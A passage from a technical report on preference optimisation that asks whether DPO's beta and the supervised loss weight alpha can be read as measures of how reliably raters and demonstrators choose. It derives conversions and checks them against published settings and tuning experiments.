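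A developer who distrusts the demonstrators may therefore need to lower either $\lambda$ or $\alpha$, depending on the kind of error they made. If they chose in a hurry and their errors were random, $\lambda$ should be lower, and the policy should exaggerate whatever tendency their responses show, as it did when a share of 0.6 became a probability of 0.78. If they copied a house template whether or not it suited the question, lowering $\lambda$ would make the policy exaggerate the template. The developer should instead lower $\alpha$, so that the comparisons can override the template.

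The likelihood already discounts comparisons for raters' random errors, so the loss weight doesn't need to. In the example with shares of 80% and 60%, with $\beta$ at its correct value of 0.29, a demonstration contributes information of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ about the policy's log-odds, and a comparison contributes $\beta^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \approx 0.021$, about an eighth as much. A developer who sets $\beta$ correctly and then also reduces the weight on comparisons because raters are noisy discounts them twice for the same noise.

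## What published settings would say about people

Developers who add an NLL loss to DPO usually publish at least some of their coefficients, so we can work out what their settings would imply about demonstrators and raters. Under a plain NLL loss, the rationality ratio is $\beta$, which most of these developers set to 0.1 regardless of the task or the raters. The mixing weights vary more, and their meaning depends on details that papers sometimes omit, such as whether the code divides a response's loss by its length.

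### The settings

Meta's developers trained Llama 3 with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. Human annotators compared responses from two different models and could then edit the one they preferred, so some chosen responses may be partly human writing. Pang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$ in Iterative RPO, their method for training a model on its own solutions to reasoning problems. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that grades other models' answers. Its developers used the Iterative RPO loss with $\alpha = 1$ but did not list $\beta$ in their account of the training.

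Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, combined three losses for models that handle images as well as text. Their method, Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), gives DPO a weight of 0.8, the NLL loss a weight of 1, and BCO a weight of 0.2. BCO pushes the implicit reward of each chosen response above a threshold and that of each rejected response below it. Dividing the NLL weight by the DPO weight gives $\alpha = 1.25$. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3*, adopted the same three-part objective for a later family of models.

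In the most recent example, from October 2026, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues wanted models to stop siding with the user so readily in personal conflicts (*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, 2026). In their method, PlurPO, a frozen copy of the model plays the user and three other people affected by the conflict. A response that all four accept is preferred to one that any of them vetoes. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with the Iterative RPO loss, at $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

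| Model or method | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | NLL of a response | Demonstration | What decided the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Not specified | A model's response, sometimes edited by an annotator | Human annotators, plus some synthetic data |
| Iterative RPO | 0.1 | 1 | Averaged over tokens | The model's own correct solution, or the dataset's | A check of the final answer |
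| MPO | 0.1 | 1.25 | Averaged over tokens | A model's response | A check of the final answer, or the way the pair was built |
| Selene Mini | Not listed | 1 | Not specified | A model's critique with a verdict, or a verdict alone | The verdict recorded in a public dataset |
| PlurPO | 0.1 | 0.5 | Averaged over tokens | The model's own response | People simulated by the model |

Only Llama 3's developers asked people to compare the responses used in training. In the other rows, any ratio would describe a program, a model or an older dataset's labels. Wang and colleagues labelled about 750,000 of MPO's pairs without having a person, model or program judge the responses. They cut a model's answer in half, had a model finish it without seeing the image, and labelled the result as worse than the original because they expected it to contain more invented detail.

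The agreement on $\beta = 0.1$ seems to be a matter of custom. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) calls 0.1 the "standard default" and attributes it to the original DPO paper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises starting at 0.1 and tuning between 0.05 and 0.5. If a developer then adds a plain NLL loss, every value in that range implies that raters are at most half as sensitive to reward as demonstrators. Pang and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, none of which implies that raters are more sensitive than demonstrators.

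Some experiments favour much smaller values. In a sweep by Kruzhilov, the run with $\beta = 0.0025$ had the lowest loss on held-out comparisons. He trained without demonstrations, but adding a plain NLL loss at that setting would imply that raters are 1/400 as sensitive as demonstrators. He also computed the held-out loss with a coefficient of one inside the logistic function, whatever $\beta$ he had used in training. That loss favours a wide margin between the two responses, so it doesn't test whether 0.0025 describes the raters.

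Papers also disagree about what a larger $\beta$ does. *Structured Style-Rewrite* warns that it would keep the policy too close to the reference, while *SP^2DPO* associates it with stronger updates. Each is right for a different stage of training, because a larger $\beta$ moves the policy faster at first but leaves it closer to the reference at the optimum.

### Converting for length and dataset size

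A likelihood uses the probability of the whole response, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Iterative RPO, MPO and PlurPO all divide the NLL loss by the number of tokens $T$, which gives the response's log-probability a weight of

$$\alpha_{\text{seq}} = \frac{\alpha}{T}$$

The published settings leave the log-probabilities inside DPO as sums, so the DPO loss uses a response's full log-probability while the supervised loss uses a small fraction of it.

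The fraction also varies between responses. In MPO's pairs without a checkable answer, chosen responses average 211 tokens but range from 20 to 1,342. With $\alpha = 1.25$, the weight on the whole response is 0.0625 for the shortest and 0.0009 for the longest. If these weights measured reliability, the writer of the shortest response would be 67 times as rational as the writer of the longest.

Zhu and colleagues discuss the same choice for the pre-training of InternVL3. Weighting every token equally lets long responses dominate the gradient, while weighting every response equally biases it towards short ones. As a compromise, they divide each response's summed loss by $\sqrt{T}$, which would reduce the factor of 67 to about 8. They do this to balance the gradient, but only equal weight on every token gives a likelihood.

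Response length can also affect the effective $\beta$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that averaging token log-probabilities in DPO, when they should be summed, changes the implicit length penalty. For two responses of equal length $T$, averaging effectively divides $\beta$ by $T$, so a nominal 0.1 becomes 0.0005 at 200 tokens. If the lengths differ, no single $\beta$ reproduces the averaged loss.

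The guide adds that including the prompt's tokens by mistake makes the effective $\beta$ wrong. This can happen when the code averages log-probabilities over tokens, but not when it sums them, because the prompt then contributes the same amount for both responses and cancels.

The sizes of the datasets require a second conversion. Suppose there are $N_D$ demonstrations and $N_C$ comparisons, all independent given the reward, and $\lambda = 1$. The joint negative log-likelihood is a sum over every observation, which we can rewrite in terms of averages:

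$$\sum_{i=1}^{N_D} L_{\text{NLL},i} + \sum_{j=1}^{N_C} L_{\text{DPO},j} = N_C\left(\overline{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \frac{N_D}{N_C}\,\overline{L}_{\text{NLL}}\right)$$

When the code averages each loss over its own dataset, the likelihood-based mixing weight is $N_D/N_C$. In the earlier example of 10,000 demonstrations and 50,000 comparisons, it is 0.2.

That figure applies if the code sums the NLL over the tokens of each response. Some code instead divides the total NLL by the total number of tokens in the demonstrations. The weight then has to be $\overline{T}\,N_D/N_C$, where $\overline{T}$ is the average demonstration length in tokens. If demonstrations average 200 tokens, the weight is 40. If the code divides each response's NLL by that response's length, as in Iterative RPO, each response would need a different $\alpha$, so no constant gives the likelihood.

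Repeated responses complicate the count of demonstrations. Pang and colleagues formed ten pairs per problem by stepping through the lists of correct and incorrect solutions together, restarting a list when it ran out. If all 30 of the model's attempts at a problem failed, the only correct solution was the one from the dataset, so it appeared in all ten pairs and the NLL loss counted one human demonstration ten times. Human solutions thus had the most influence on the problems that were hardest for the model. This may help training, but a likelihood would include each solution only once.

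### One setting, several claims

If Llama 3's NLL loss is a true likelihood, then $\lambda = 1$ and the rationality ratio is $\beta = 0.1$, so raters are one tenth as rational as demonstrators.

A developer might instead take $\alpha$ as the demonstrator exponent, reasoning that a smaller weight means less reliable demonstrators. This is only approximately true, and only while the policy is close to the reference. With a summed loss, $\lambda = 0.2$ and the ratio is $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$, which would make raters half as rational as demonstrators.

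Meta's developers did not specify whether they summed or averaged their term over tokens, but they described it as similar to the one in Iterative RPO, which is an average. If they averaged, the exponent for an illustrative response of 200 tokens would be $0.2/200 = 0.001$ and the ratio would be $0.1/0.001 = 100$, which would mean that raters are 100 times as rational as demonstrators. At 284 tokens, the average response length in Llama 3's preference data, the ratio would be 142.

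The same conversions apply to the other methods that report a $\beta$. The third column shows the ratio for a summed loss, although three of the four methods average the loss.

| Model or method | NLL as a likelihood | $\alpha$ as exponent, summed loss | $\alpha$ as exponent, averaged over 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 |
| PlurPO | 0.1 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Iterative RPO | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 |
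| MPO | 0.1 | 0.08 | 16 |

These ratios imply very different behaviour. In the earlier example of the two notes, 56% of raters preferred the polite one at a ratio of 0.1, and 76% did at a ratio of 0.5. At a ratio of 100, the odds against a given rater preferring the curt note are $10^{100}$ to 1.

Among these readings, only $\lambda = 1$ makes the NLL loss an exact likelihood, so 0.1 is the most plausible value for what the loss assumes. But Llama 3's weight of 0.2 does not fit that reading either. Llama 3 has one chosen response for every comparison, so if each counted as a demonstration, the likelihood-based $\alpha$ would be 1 with a summed loss. Averaging the loss over 284 tokens and weighting it by 0.2 makes each chosen response count as 1/1,420 of a demonstration.

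In this example, dividing by the length of the response changes the exponent reading by a factor of 200, but it can't affect how reliable Meta's annotators are. To treat $\alpha$ as a fact about people, a reader would need to know the averaging convention before deciding which group was more reliable.

### Who is the demonstrator?

So far the calculation has treated the chosen response as written by a demonstrator. In most of the published settings, a model wrote the response and something else selected it. The demonstrator is then a combination of the two, and we can derive how rational it would appear. This derivation is new to this report.

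Suppose both responses in a comparison are independent samples from the reference policy, and a rater with coefficient $b_C$ picks the winner. A given response $y$ could be either of the two samples, so the probability that the winner is $y$ is

$$\pi_w(y) = 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\;\sigma\big(b_C\,[r(y) - r(y')]\big)$$

When $z$ is small, $\sigma(z)$ is approximately $1/2 + z/4$. Substituting this, and writing $\bar r$ for the average reward under the reference policy, gives

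$$\pi_w(y) \approx \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left[1 + \frac{b_C}{2}\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)\right]$$

For small reward differences, a demonstrator with coefficient $b_D$ who starts from the same reference policy chooses $y$ with probability

$$\pi_D(y) \approx \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big[1 + b_D\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)\big]$$

The two expressions match when $b_D = b_C/2$. The winner of two samples therefore looks like it came from a demonstrator with half the rater's coefficient, so the rationality ratio is 2. With a plain NLL loss, the consistent value of $\beta$ would be 2, 20 times the usual 0.1.

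The coefficient falls because the rater chooses between only two responses, both sampled at random. Even a perfect rater has to choose a poor response when both are poor. In the formula for $\pi_w$, $\sigma$ never exceeds one, so no response can win more than twice as often as the reference policy produces it. The ratio therefore rises above 2 as raters become more reliable.

Take two responses, A and B, that are equally likely under the reference policy. A quarter of the pairs contain A twice, a quarter contain B twice, and half contain one of each. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A wins in $0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 55\%$ of all pairs. Dividing the raters' log-odds by the winners' log-odds gives the ratio:

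| Raters who prefer A to B | Winners that are A | Rationality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 2.0 |
| 73% | 61.5% | 2.1 |
| 90% | 70% | 2.6 |
| 99% | 74.5% | 4.3 |

At 60%, the NLL loss on the winners is lowest when the policy gives A a probability of 55%. The DPO loss is lowest at the same probability with $\beta = 2$, and at 98% with $\beta = 0.1$.

The ratio depends on how the developer collects the pairs. If every pair contains one A and one B, as in the earlier example of reused winners, the ratio is 1. It is also 1 if the developer discards pairs that contain the same response twice. Meta's developers discarded pairs whose responses annotators had rated as similar, which probably makes their winners look more rational than the calculation for two random samples suggests.

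A larger field also brings the winner closer to the rater. If the rater chooses the best of $n$ samples by the Boltzmann formula, the same approximation gives

$$b_D = \frac{n-1}{n}\,b_C$$

so the ratio is $n/(n-1)$, which is 2 for a pair, 1.33 for four samples and close to 1 for a large field. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, generated several candidates for each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and the worst. The best response in such a pair has beaten the whole field, not only the response beside it in the dataset.

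### How well the calculation fits real pairs

Shen and colleagues offer some support for assuming that reward differences are small. They found that the two responses in a pair were much more alike when the model in training had generated both than when they came from other models, and they argue that such similar responses are hard for a reward model to rank. However, similar responses can still receive different rewards, since two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ in one digit and only one of them pass an answer check.

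If reward in Iterative RPO depends only on the final answer, the answer check behaves like a rater with an infinite rationality coefficient. The model's own winners are samples from the reference policy restricted to correct answers, and a demonstrator with an infinite coefficient would sample the same way. The ratio of the two coefficients is infinity divided by infinity, so the data do not determine it and the 0.1 in the loss cannot be an estimate of it.

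For Llama 3, the two responses came from different models. If those models are equally good on average, the approximation still gives half the rater's coefficient, but the demonstrators' starting habit becomes an even mixture of the two models rather than the reference policy. The approximation fits edited responses even less well, because an annotator who improves the winner has written part of it, and the calculation doesn't account for how sensitive that writing is to reward.

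The source of the candidates matters in PlurPO too. Each prompt has ten candidates, and some come from asking the model to answer from the point of view of another person in the conflict, so they are not samples from the reference policy responding to the user's prompt. After training, the model sometimes replied as if it were a character in the user's story, for instance by describing its own hurt feelings.

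In the sweep that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used to choose $\alpha$, this happened in 0.6% of responses without the NLL loss, 1.8% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 12.9% at $\alpha = 0.8$. They suspect the training objective is responsible. We would expect this pattern if the NLL loss trains the model to copy the candidates' voice along with whatever made them acceptable. Applying an NLL loss to chosen responses trains the model to imitate their writer as well as their selector, and the writer here was a model playing a role.

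Selene Mini is unusual because the model is being trained as a judge. In 30% of its training pairs, the chosen response is only a verdict. When the task is to say which of two answers is better, the verdict comes from an existing preference dataset, usually from a human annotator's choice, and the rejected response is the opposite verdict. The annotator is then both demonstrator and rater, and a single choice fills both roles.

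If the starting model favours neither verdict, this is the example in which every pair contains both A and B, so the two losses agree only at $\beta = 1$. In the pairs that also contain a critique, a model wrote the reasoning after being prompted to defend a particular verdict. Its skill at arguing for an assigned verdict is weak evidence of how reliably anyone would have reached that verdict.

### The same judgement, counted twice

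Setting $\beta$ to 2 would make the losses agree in the calculation with two random samples, but it wouldn't make the combined loss a valid joint likelihood. A joint likelihood needs independent observations, and the winner of a comparison is not independent of the comparison. The probability of drawing the pair and seeing $y_1$ win is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)\;\sigma\big(b_C\,[r(y_1) - r(y_2)]\big)$$

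The first two factors come from the frozen reference policy and do not depend on the reward being estimated. The negative logarithm of the third factor is the DPO loss. The DPO loss therefore already uses all the evidence about reward, and the NLL loss on $y_1$ uses it again. In the formula $\alpha = N_D/N_C$, reused winners do not count towards $N_D$, so the likelihood-based mixing weight is zero.

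We can calculate how much evidence the second count adds. Let $V$ be the variance of reward under the reference policy, and suppose we want to estimate the scale of the reward. The average squared difference between two independent samples is $2V$. For small differences, a comparison carries information of

$$\frac{b_C^2}{4} \times 2V = \frac{b_C^2\,V}{2}$$

If we saw only the winner, it would be a demonstration with coefficient $b_C/2$ and would carry information of $b_C^2\,V/4$, half of the information in the comparison. Treating the winner and the comparison as separate observations therefore counts one and a half times the information each judgement contains, even when both coefficients are right.

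At the usual settings the imbalance can be far greater. For two responses that are equally likely under both the policy and the reference, the curvature of the DPO loss with respect to the policy's log-odds is $\beta^2/4$, or 0.0025 at $\beta = 0.1$. A summed NLL loss with $\alpha = 1$ has a curvature of 0.25, so this second count of the judgement has a hundred times the influence of the DPO loss. Averaging the NLL loss over tokens reverses the imbalance and happens to keep the double counting small. With Llama 3's weight and a response of 284 tokens, the NLL curvature is about 0.00018, one fourteenth of DPO's.

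MPO counts each label a third time, because BCO also uses it to decide which responses should be above the threshold. The data contain no separate judgments of individual responses. We could still interpret BCO as feedback from imaginary raters who approve or reject one response at a time, but the loss gives them the same $\beta$ as the raters who compare responses.

Because of the double counting, the two losses also share errors. If a person compares two responses carelessly, the NLL loss reinforces the mistake, whereas an independent demonstration might have offset it.

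The NLL term may still be useful to a developer who wants to stabilise training. *GroupDPO* (2026) compares $\alpha = 1$ with $\alpha = 0$ for several methods that learn from groups of responses. Including the term improved average performance across methods and models, and in online training several runs without it collapsed after early gains. Yet if the chosen responses are samples from the reference policy, $\alpha = 0$ is the weight that follows from a likelihood. The evidence for $\alpha = 1$ is therefore about optimisation, and it would be hard to turn into a claim about how well people choose.

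### One coefficient for every rater and prompt

Using a single $\beta$ also assumes that people do not differ from one another. *SP^2DPO* points out that one global value treats every comparison as equally informative and equally noisy, whether it concerns a serious safety violation or a minor point of style. Llama 3's developers applied $\beta = 0.1$ to all of their preference data, of which 82% is general English and the rest covers coding, other languages, reasoning and tool use. Raters probably agree more about whether a program runs than about which of two anecdotes is funnier.

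Differences in reward can explain some of this variation without any change in the coefficient. If working code is much better than broken code, even a fairly noisy rater will usually choose the working code. The coefficient has to vary when people judge differences of the same size more or less reliably, for example because a task is outside their expertise.

Averaging over such people does not produce a typical rater whom one coefficient can describe. Suppose half the raters have $b_C = 3$ and half have $b_C = 1$. For each reward difference, we can find the majority among all raters and the single coefficient that would produce it:

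| Reward difference | Raters with $b_C = 3$ | Raters with $b_C = 1$ | All raters | Single coefficient that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 65% | 55% | 60% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 95% | 73% | 84% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 95% | 98% | 1.2 |

When the difference is small, the fitted coefficient is the average of the two groups' coefficients. When it is large, the careful raters hardly ever err, so the careless ones make almost all the mistakes. With the same raters, a developer would therefore estimate a lower coefficient from easy comparisons than from hard ones.

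Meta's annotators recorded some of this variation by marking each preference as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. The developers kept only the two strongest grades for DPO, and the DPO loss treats those two alike. Because this leaves out the weaker preferences, any coefficient fitted to the remaining pairs would describe raters on the choices they felt strongly about, and would probably overstate how reliable they are on other choices.

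PlurPO's winners depend on a veto rule that no Bradley–Terry coefficient describes. Any one of the four simulated people can reject a response. If each independently vetoed an acceptable response 5% of the time, it would pass only $0.95^4$, or about 81%, of the time. Adding people would make wrongful rejections more common, even if each person judged as reliably as before.

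## Whether tuned values follow human noise

Developers usually set $\beta$ and $\alpha$ by training several models and keeping the one that scores best. If $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose, this tuning should produce a smaller value with careless raters than with careful ones. The published sweeps give only partial evidence, because most vary the coefficient but not the raters.

### What a benchmark score selects

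*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) scored each setting by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's chosen response. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing the settings as two nested problems. The inner problem trains a model under given settings, and the outer problem searches for the settings whose model does best on a held-out evaluation, AlpacaEval 2.0 in the paper's experiments. The outer problem does not score settings on how well they predict raters' choices.

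Such a score can be higher at a value that misdescribes people. In the earlier example, demonstrators wrote response A 80% of the time, raters preferred it 60% of the time, and $\beta = 0.29$ fitted both groups. With $\alpha = 0.1$, lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the policy's share of A from 80% to 86%. If A is better, a good judge will score that policy higher, even though $\beta = 0.1$ fits neither group. The developer may still be right to use this value, since the aim was a good model.

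Scoring tuned values on held-out comparisons would be closer to a test of the model of the raters. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) did something like this in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, choosing $\beta$ and the learning rate by the lowest loss on a held-out set. For standard DPO they tried only 0.01 and 0.1 for $\beta$, and the labels in the main experiments came from UltraFeedback, so the raters were GPT-4.

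Even with human labels and a finer grid, this would not reveal the raters' coefficient. DPO widens the gap $h$ until $\sigma(\beta h)$ matches the size of the raters' majority, so with ample data and a flexible policy, every $\beta$ predicts held-out comparisons equally well. Any differences in the loss come from limited data or incomplete training, and Yuan and colleagues trained for a single pass. Determining which $h$ is right requires demonstrations or other evidence about the policy.

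### Two readings, two directions

A change in how noisy the raters are can distinguish the two readings of $\beta$. Since $\beta = b_C\,\tau$, noisier raters imply a smaller $\beta$ if the KL coefficient $\tau$ stays fixed. A developer who treats $\beta$ as a regulariser would instead raise it, because poor data are a reason to stay closer to the reference policy.

Suppose careful raters prefer the polite note to the curt one 73% of the time, so that $b_C$ times the reward difference is 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO settles at $h = 10$. Now suppose the raters hurry and $b_C$ halves. The majority falls to 62%, and the developer has three options:

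| Response to the hurried raters | $\beta$ | $h$ at the optimum | Change in the reference policy's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve $\beta$ | 0.05 | 10 | about 22,000 times |
| Leave $\beta$ alone | 0.1 | 5 | about 150 times |
| Double $\beta$ | 0.2 | 2.5 | about 12 times |

Halving $\beta$ restores the policy that careful raters would have produced, which makes sense if the notes are as good as before and only the ratings have become less reliable. Doubling $\beta$ makes sense if the dataset is small, because a 62% majority is then more likely to be due to chance. Even if $\beta$ is left alone, the policy becomes more cautious, because weaker majorities produce a smaller $h$.

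Keeping $\tau$ fixed is difficult because DPO users set only the product, $\beta = \tau b_C$. A developer who believed that $b_C$ had halved could double $\tau$ as a precaution and end up with the same $\beta$. An unchanged $\beta$ would therefore be compatible with both readings.

A better experiment would keep the prompts, responses and benchmark the same and change only the raters. The same policy would then score best on the benchmark in both cases. With ample data, the $\beta$ that produces this policy is proportional to $b_C$, so the two tuned values would have the same ratio as the two groups' coefficients, even though neither value means much alone. With less data, noise also makes the estimated rewards worse, which pushes the tuned $\beta$ up. Whether the tuned $\beta$ was higher or lower for the noisier group would show which effect was larger.

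Collecting more comparisons from the same people would be a second test, since only the pessimism theorem implies that $\beta$ should shrink as the data grow.

### Similar and dissimilar responses

Wu and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that the right $\beta$ depends on the data. They used Anthropic's HH dataset, about 170,000 dialogues in which a human annotator chose between two responses. These pairs were the "low gap" pairs, since both responses were usually reasonable. For the "high gap" pairs, they kept the chosen response and replaced the rejected one with the output of a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, after supervised fine-tuning. No annotator compared the responses in these new pairs.

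They then trained Pythia models of three sizes. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model on low-gap pairs, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33%. On high-gap pairs, a larger $\beta$ tended to raise the win rate. With an equal mixture of the two, the effect of $\beta$ was less regular.

Wu and colleagues attribute the results to regularisation. They consider low-gap pairs informative, so the policy can safely move a long way, and high-gap pairs poor data that a policy with a small $\beta$ will overfit. The shape of the loss supports this explanation. When every label favours the dataset's response over Pythia's, the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, and training slows only as the gradient fades. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ in the gradient drops to a tenth of its starting value at $h = 29$ when $\beta = 0.1$, but at $h = 5.9$ when $\beta = 0.5$.

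The rationality reading is also consistent with these results. Labels that always favour the same source look like the work of an extremely reliable rater, which calls for a large $\beta$. People choosing between two similar responses will disagree more often, which looks like a smaller $b_C$. Strictly, this second inference is a mistake, because the small difference in reward already explains the disagreement and the annotators may be as careful as ever. But a developer who tunes one number for a whole dataset cannot easily tell whether disagreement comes from similar responses or less careful annotators.

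So the experiment does not distinguish between the readings, because the pairs that Wu and colleagues consider worse data also have more predictable labels, and both facts favour a larger $\beta$. An experiment that could distinguish between them would need careful and careless judgements of the same pairs.

### A separate coefficient for each pair

Wu and colleagues went on to adjust $\beta$ during training. Let $M$ be the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $M_0$ a running average of this margin. Their rule for a single pair is

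$$\beta_i = \beta_0\,[1 + k\,(M_i - M_0)]$$

where $\beta_0$ is typically 0.1 and $k$ is between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a pair whose margin is one unit above average gets 0.15, and a pair one unit below gets 0.05. Separate values for every pair can make training unstable, so the final method applies the rule to the average margin of a batch. It also filters out pairs with extreme margins before calculating the average.

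Wu and colleagues suspect labelling errors where the margin is strongly negative, meaning that the model scores the rejected response much higher than the chosen one. Their rule gives such pairs a small $\beta$, which is consistent with the rationality reading of a doubtful judgement. This is hard to reconcile with their general advice to raise $\beta$ as a precaution when data are poor, although the filter should remove many of these pairs.

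*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) sets $\beta$ for each pair by a different criterion. Its method, ε-DPO, estimates how the log-odds between the two responses would change if $\beta$ were slightly smaller or larger. It lowers $\beta$ for a pair if a smaller value would separate the chosen response from the rejected one more clearly, and raises $\beta$ if a larger value would. The average $\beta$ over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

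We can work out what this criterion does in an idealised case. The optimal policy for a KL coefficient of $\beta/\lambda$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_\theta^{\lambda}$, if $\pi_\theta$ is optimal for $\beta$. Its log-odds between the two responses are therefore the reference policy's log-odds plus $\lambda h$. Lowering $\beta$ corresponds to a $\lambda$ above one, which increases the log-odds only if $h$ is positive. If we ignore a correction from normalising the probabilities at each token, ε-DPO lowers $\beta$ when the policy has moved towards the chosen response and raises it when the policy has moved away from that response.

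This is nearly the reverse of the rule in β-DPO. When the model ranks a pair opposite to its label, so that $h$ is negative, β-DPO gives the pair a smaller $\beta$ and ε-DPO a larger one. In a likelihood, a larger $\beta$ means treating the label as more reliable, so the two methods make opposite adjustments for these labels. Yet Wu and colleagues report that β-DPO outperforms ordinary DPO, and Lee and colleagues report that ε-DPO outperforms both. If opposite treatments of the same doubtful label can both help, a better score is weak evidence that a method has measured how reliable the label is.

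Lee and colleagues describe $\beta$ both as the strength of the KL penalty and as the inverse temperature of a classifier that predicts the preferred response. The second description makes $\beta$ close to a rationality coefficient, but the classifier is the policy itself. They find that the adjusted values reflect the model's confusion about a pair, which may have little to do with the rater's confusion. They tested the method on UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4's labels, and on HH, which has human labels. For the HH evaluation, they used another model, PairRM, to pick the winning responses, so human judgement entered the training data but not the final score.

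SP²DPO comes closest to setting $\beta$ by reliability. Before training, three language models examine each of 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs, using three different prompts. They estimate the size of the difference, $m$, and their confidence, $c$, that the difference is real and the label justified, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For a single annotation, the rule is

$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27\,m_i c_i$$

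A large difference with a convincing label, say $m = 0.8$ and $c = 0.9$, gets $\beta = 0.22$. If the annotators doubt the label and $c$ falls to 0.3, $\beta$ falls to 0.09. The rationality reading predicts a change in this direction.

The other factor, $m$, fits that reading less well, because the size of a difference belongs in the reward, not in the coefficient. Lowering $\beta$ for small differences treats judgements about them as less reliable, even when the annotators are certain about the label.

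He and colleagues compared the method with ordinary DPO, for which they tuned a single $\beta$, on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 improved for two of the four. This is modest support for lowering $\beta$ when a label is in doubt. The rule multiplies confidence by size, so the comparison does not show which of the two helped. The raters were also GPT-4, so the result concerns, at most, one model's reliability as estimated by three others.

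### Sweeps with model judges

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* describes an October 2026 sweep of much smaller $\beta$ values (0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002). The sweep used creative-writing models trained by online DPO, in which the current policy keeps producing new pairs of stories and a judge model labels them. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, the "gold" evaluator, compared the resulting stories, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Gold Elo was reportedly highest at 0.002, the smallest value tested.

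The best value was at the edge of the range, so an even smaller one might have done better. A small $\beta$ could mean that the judge was noisy, or that the policy could move far from the reference without harm, especially since the judge kept labelling new responses as the policy changed. A sweep of $\beta$ with one judge cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The training procedure also removed some noise before computing the loss. It showed the judge each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. Under the rationality reading, this should make the remaining labels more reliable and raise the appropriate $\beta$.

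A better test could use a judge from the same study before and after training. This 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold evaluator on 60.0% of pairs before training and 83.2% afterwards. The log-odds of agreement are 0.41 and 1.60, so if all the pairs had the same reward difference, $b_C$ would be about four times as large for the trained judge. Sweeping $\beta$ separately for each version would show whether the best value also rose about fourfold. However, the researchers did not run every combination of settings, and they found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories poorly predicted how well it trained a policy.

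The gold evaluator's link to human judgement is indirect too. Its training labels came from votes on Reddit stories, and it matched those votes on 79% of held-out pairs. A $\beta$ that scores well with this evaluator may not be the one whose stories people would prefer.

### Disagreement between people

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about what counts as human noise. It reports a survey in which 15,000 people in five countries chose between responses that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, and the English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of those preferences.

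One of their examples is a grieving user. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the religious reply, 40% prefer the secular one, and each rater chooses the kind they prefer 90% of the time. The religious reply then wins 58% of comparisons. The log-odds of that pooled result are 0.32, about a seventh of each individual rater's 2.2. A developer who interpreted the pooled figure as a rationality coefficient would conclude that the raters were very unreliable, when most of their disagreement came from wanting different replies.

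Halving $\beta$, or dividing it by seven, would be the wrong correction here, because the policy would then almost always produce what the slim majority prefers, as if the minority had made mistakes. Raising $\beta$ would keep more of the reference policy's variety, but that policy may have favoured one group from the start.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models with DPO, and reportedly raised $\beta$ to 0.2 to stop training from collapsing. That is a reason to raise $\beta$ to regularise training. It doesn't count against reading $\beta$ as a measure of human rationality, though, because a need for stability doesn't show that the raters had become more or less reliable.

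### What flipping labels should do

A simple way to control noise is to reverse a known share of the labels. The two readings then make numerical predictions, which we can derive. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, the better response wins with probability

$$P' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(b_C\,\Delta r)$$

For small reward differences, this is close to a Boltzmann rater whose coefficient is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,b_C$. Flipping 20% of the labels should therefore reduce $\beta$ by about 40% if the aim is to recover the original policy. For larger differences the reduction has to be greater:

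| Raters who prefer the better response | After flipping 20% of labels | $\beta$ that replaces 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.060 |
| 73% | 64% | 0.057 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.041 |

A fall in the tuned $\beta$ from 0.1 to around 0.05 would favour the rationality reading, and a rise above 0.1 would favour the regulariser reading. The range in the last column shows that no single smaller $\beta$ can exactly undo the flips, because random flips cap agreement and Boltzmann noise does not. Drawing new labels from a Bradley–Terry model with a known reward and a smaller $b_C$ would avoid this problem.

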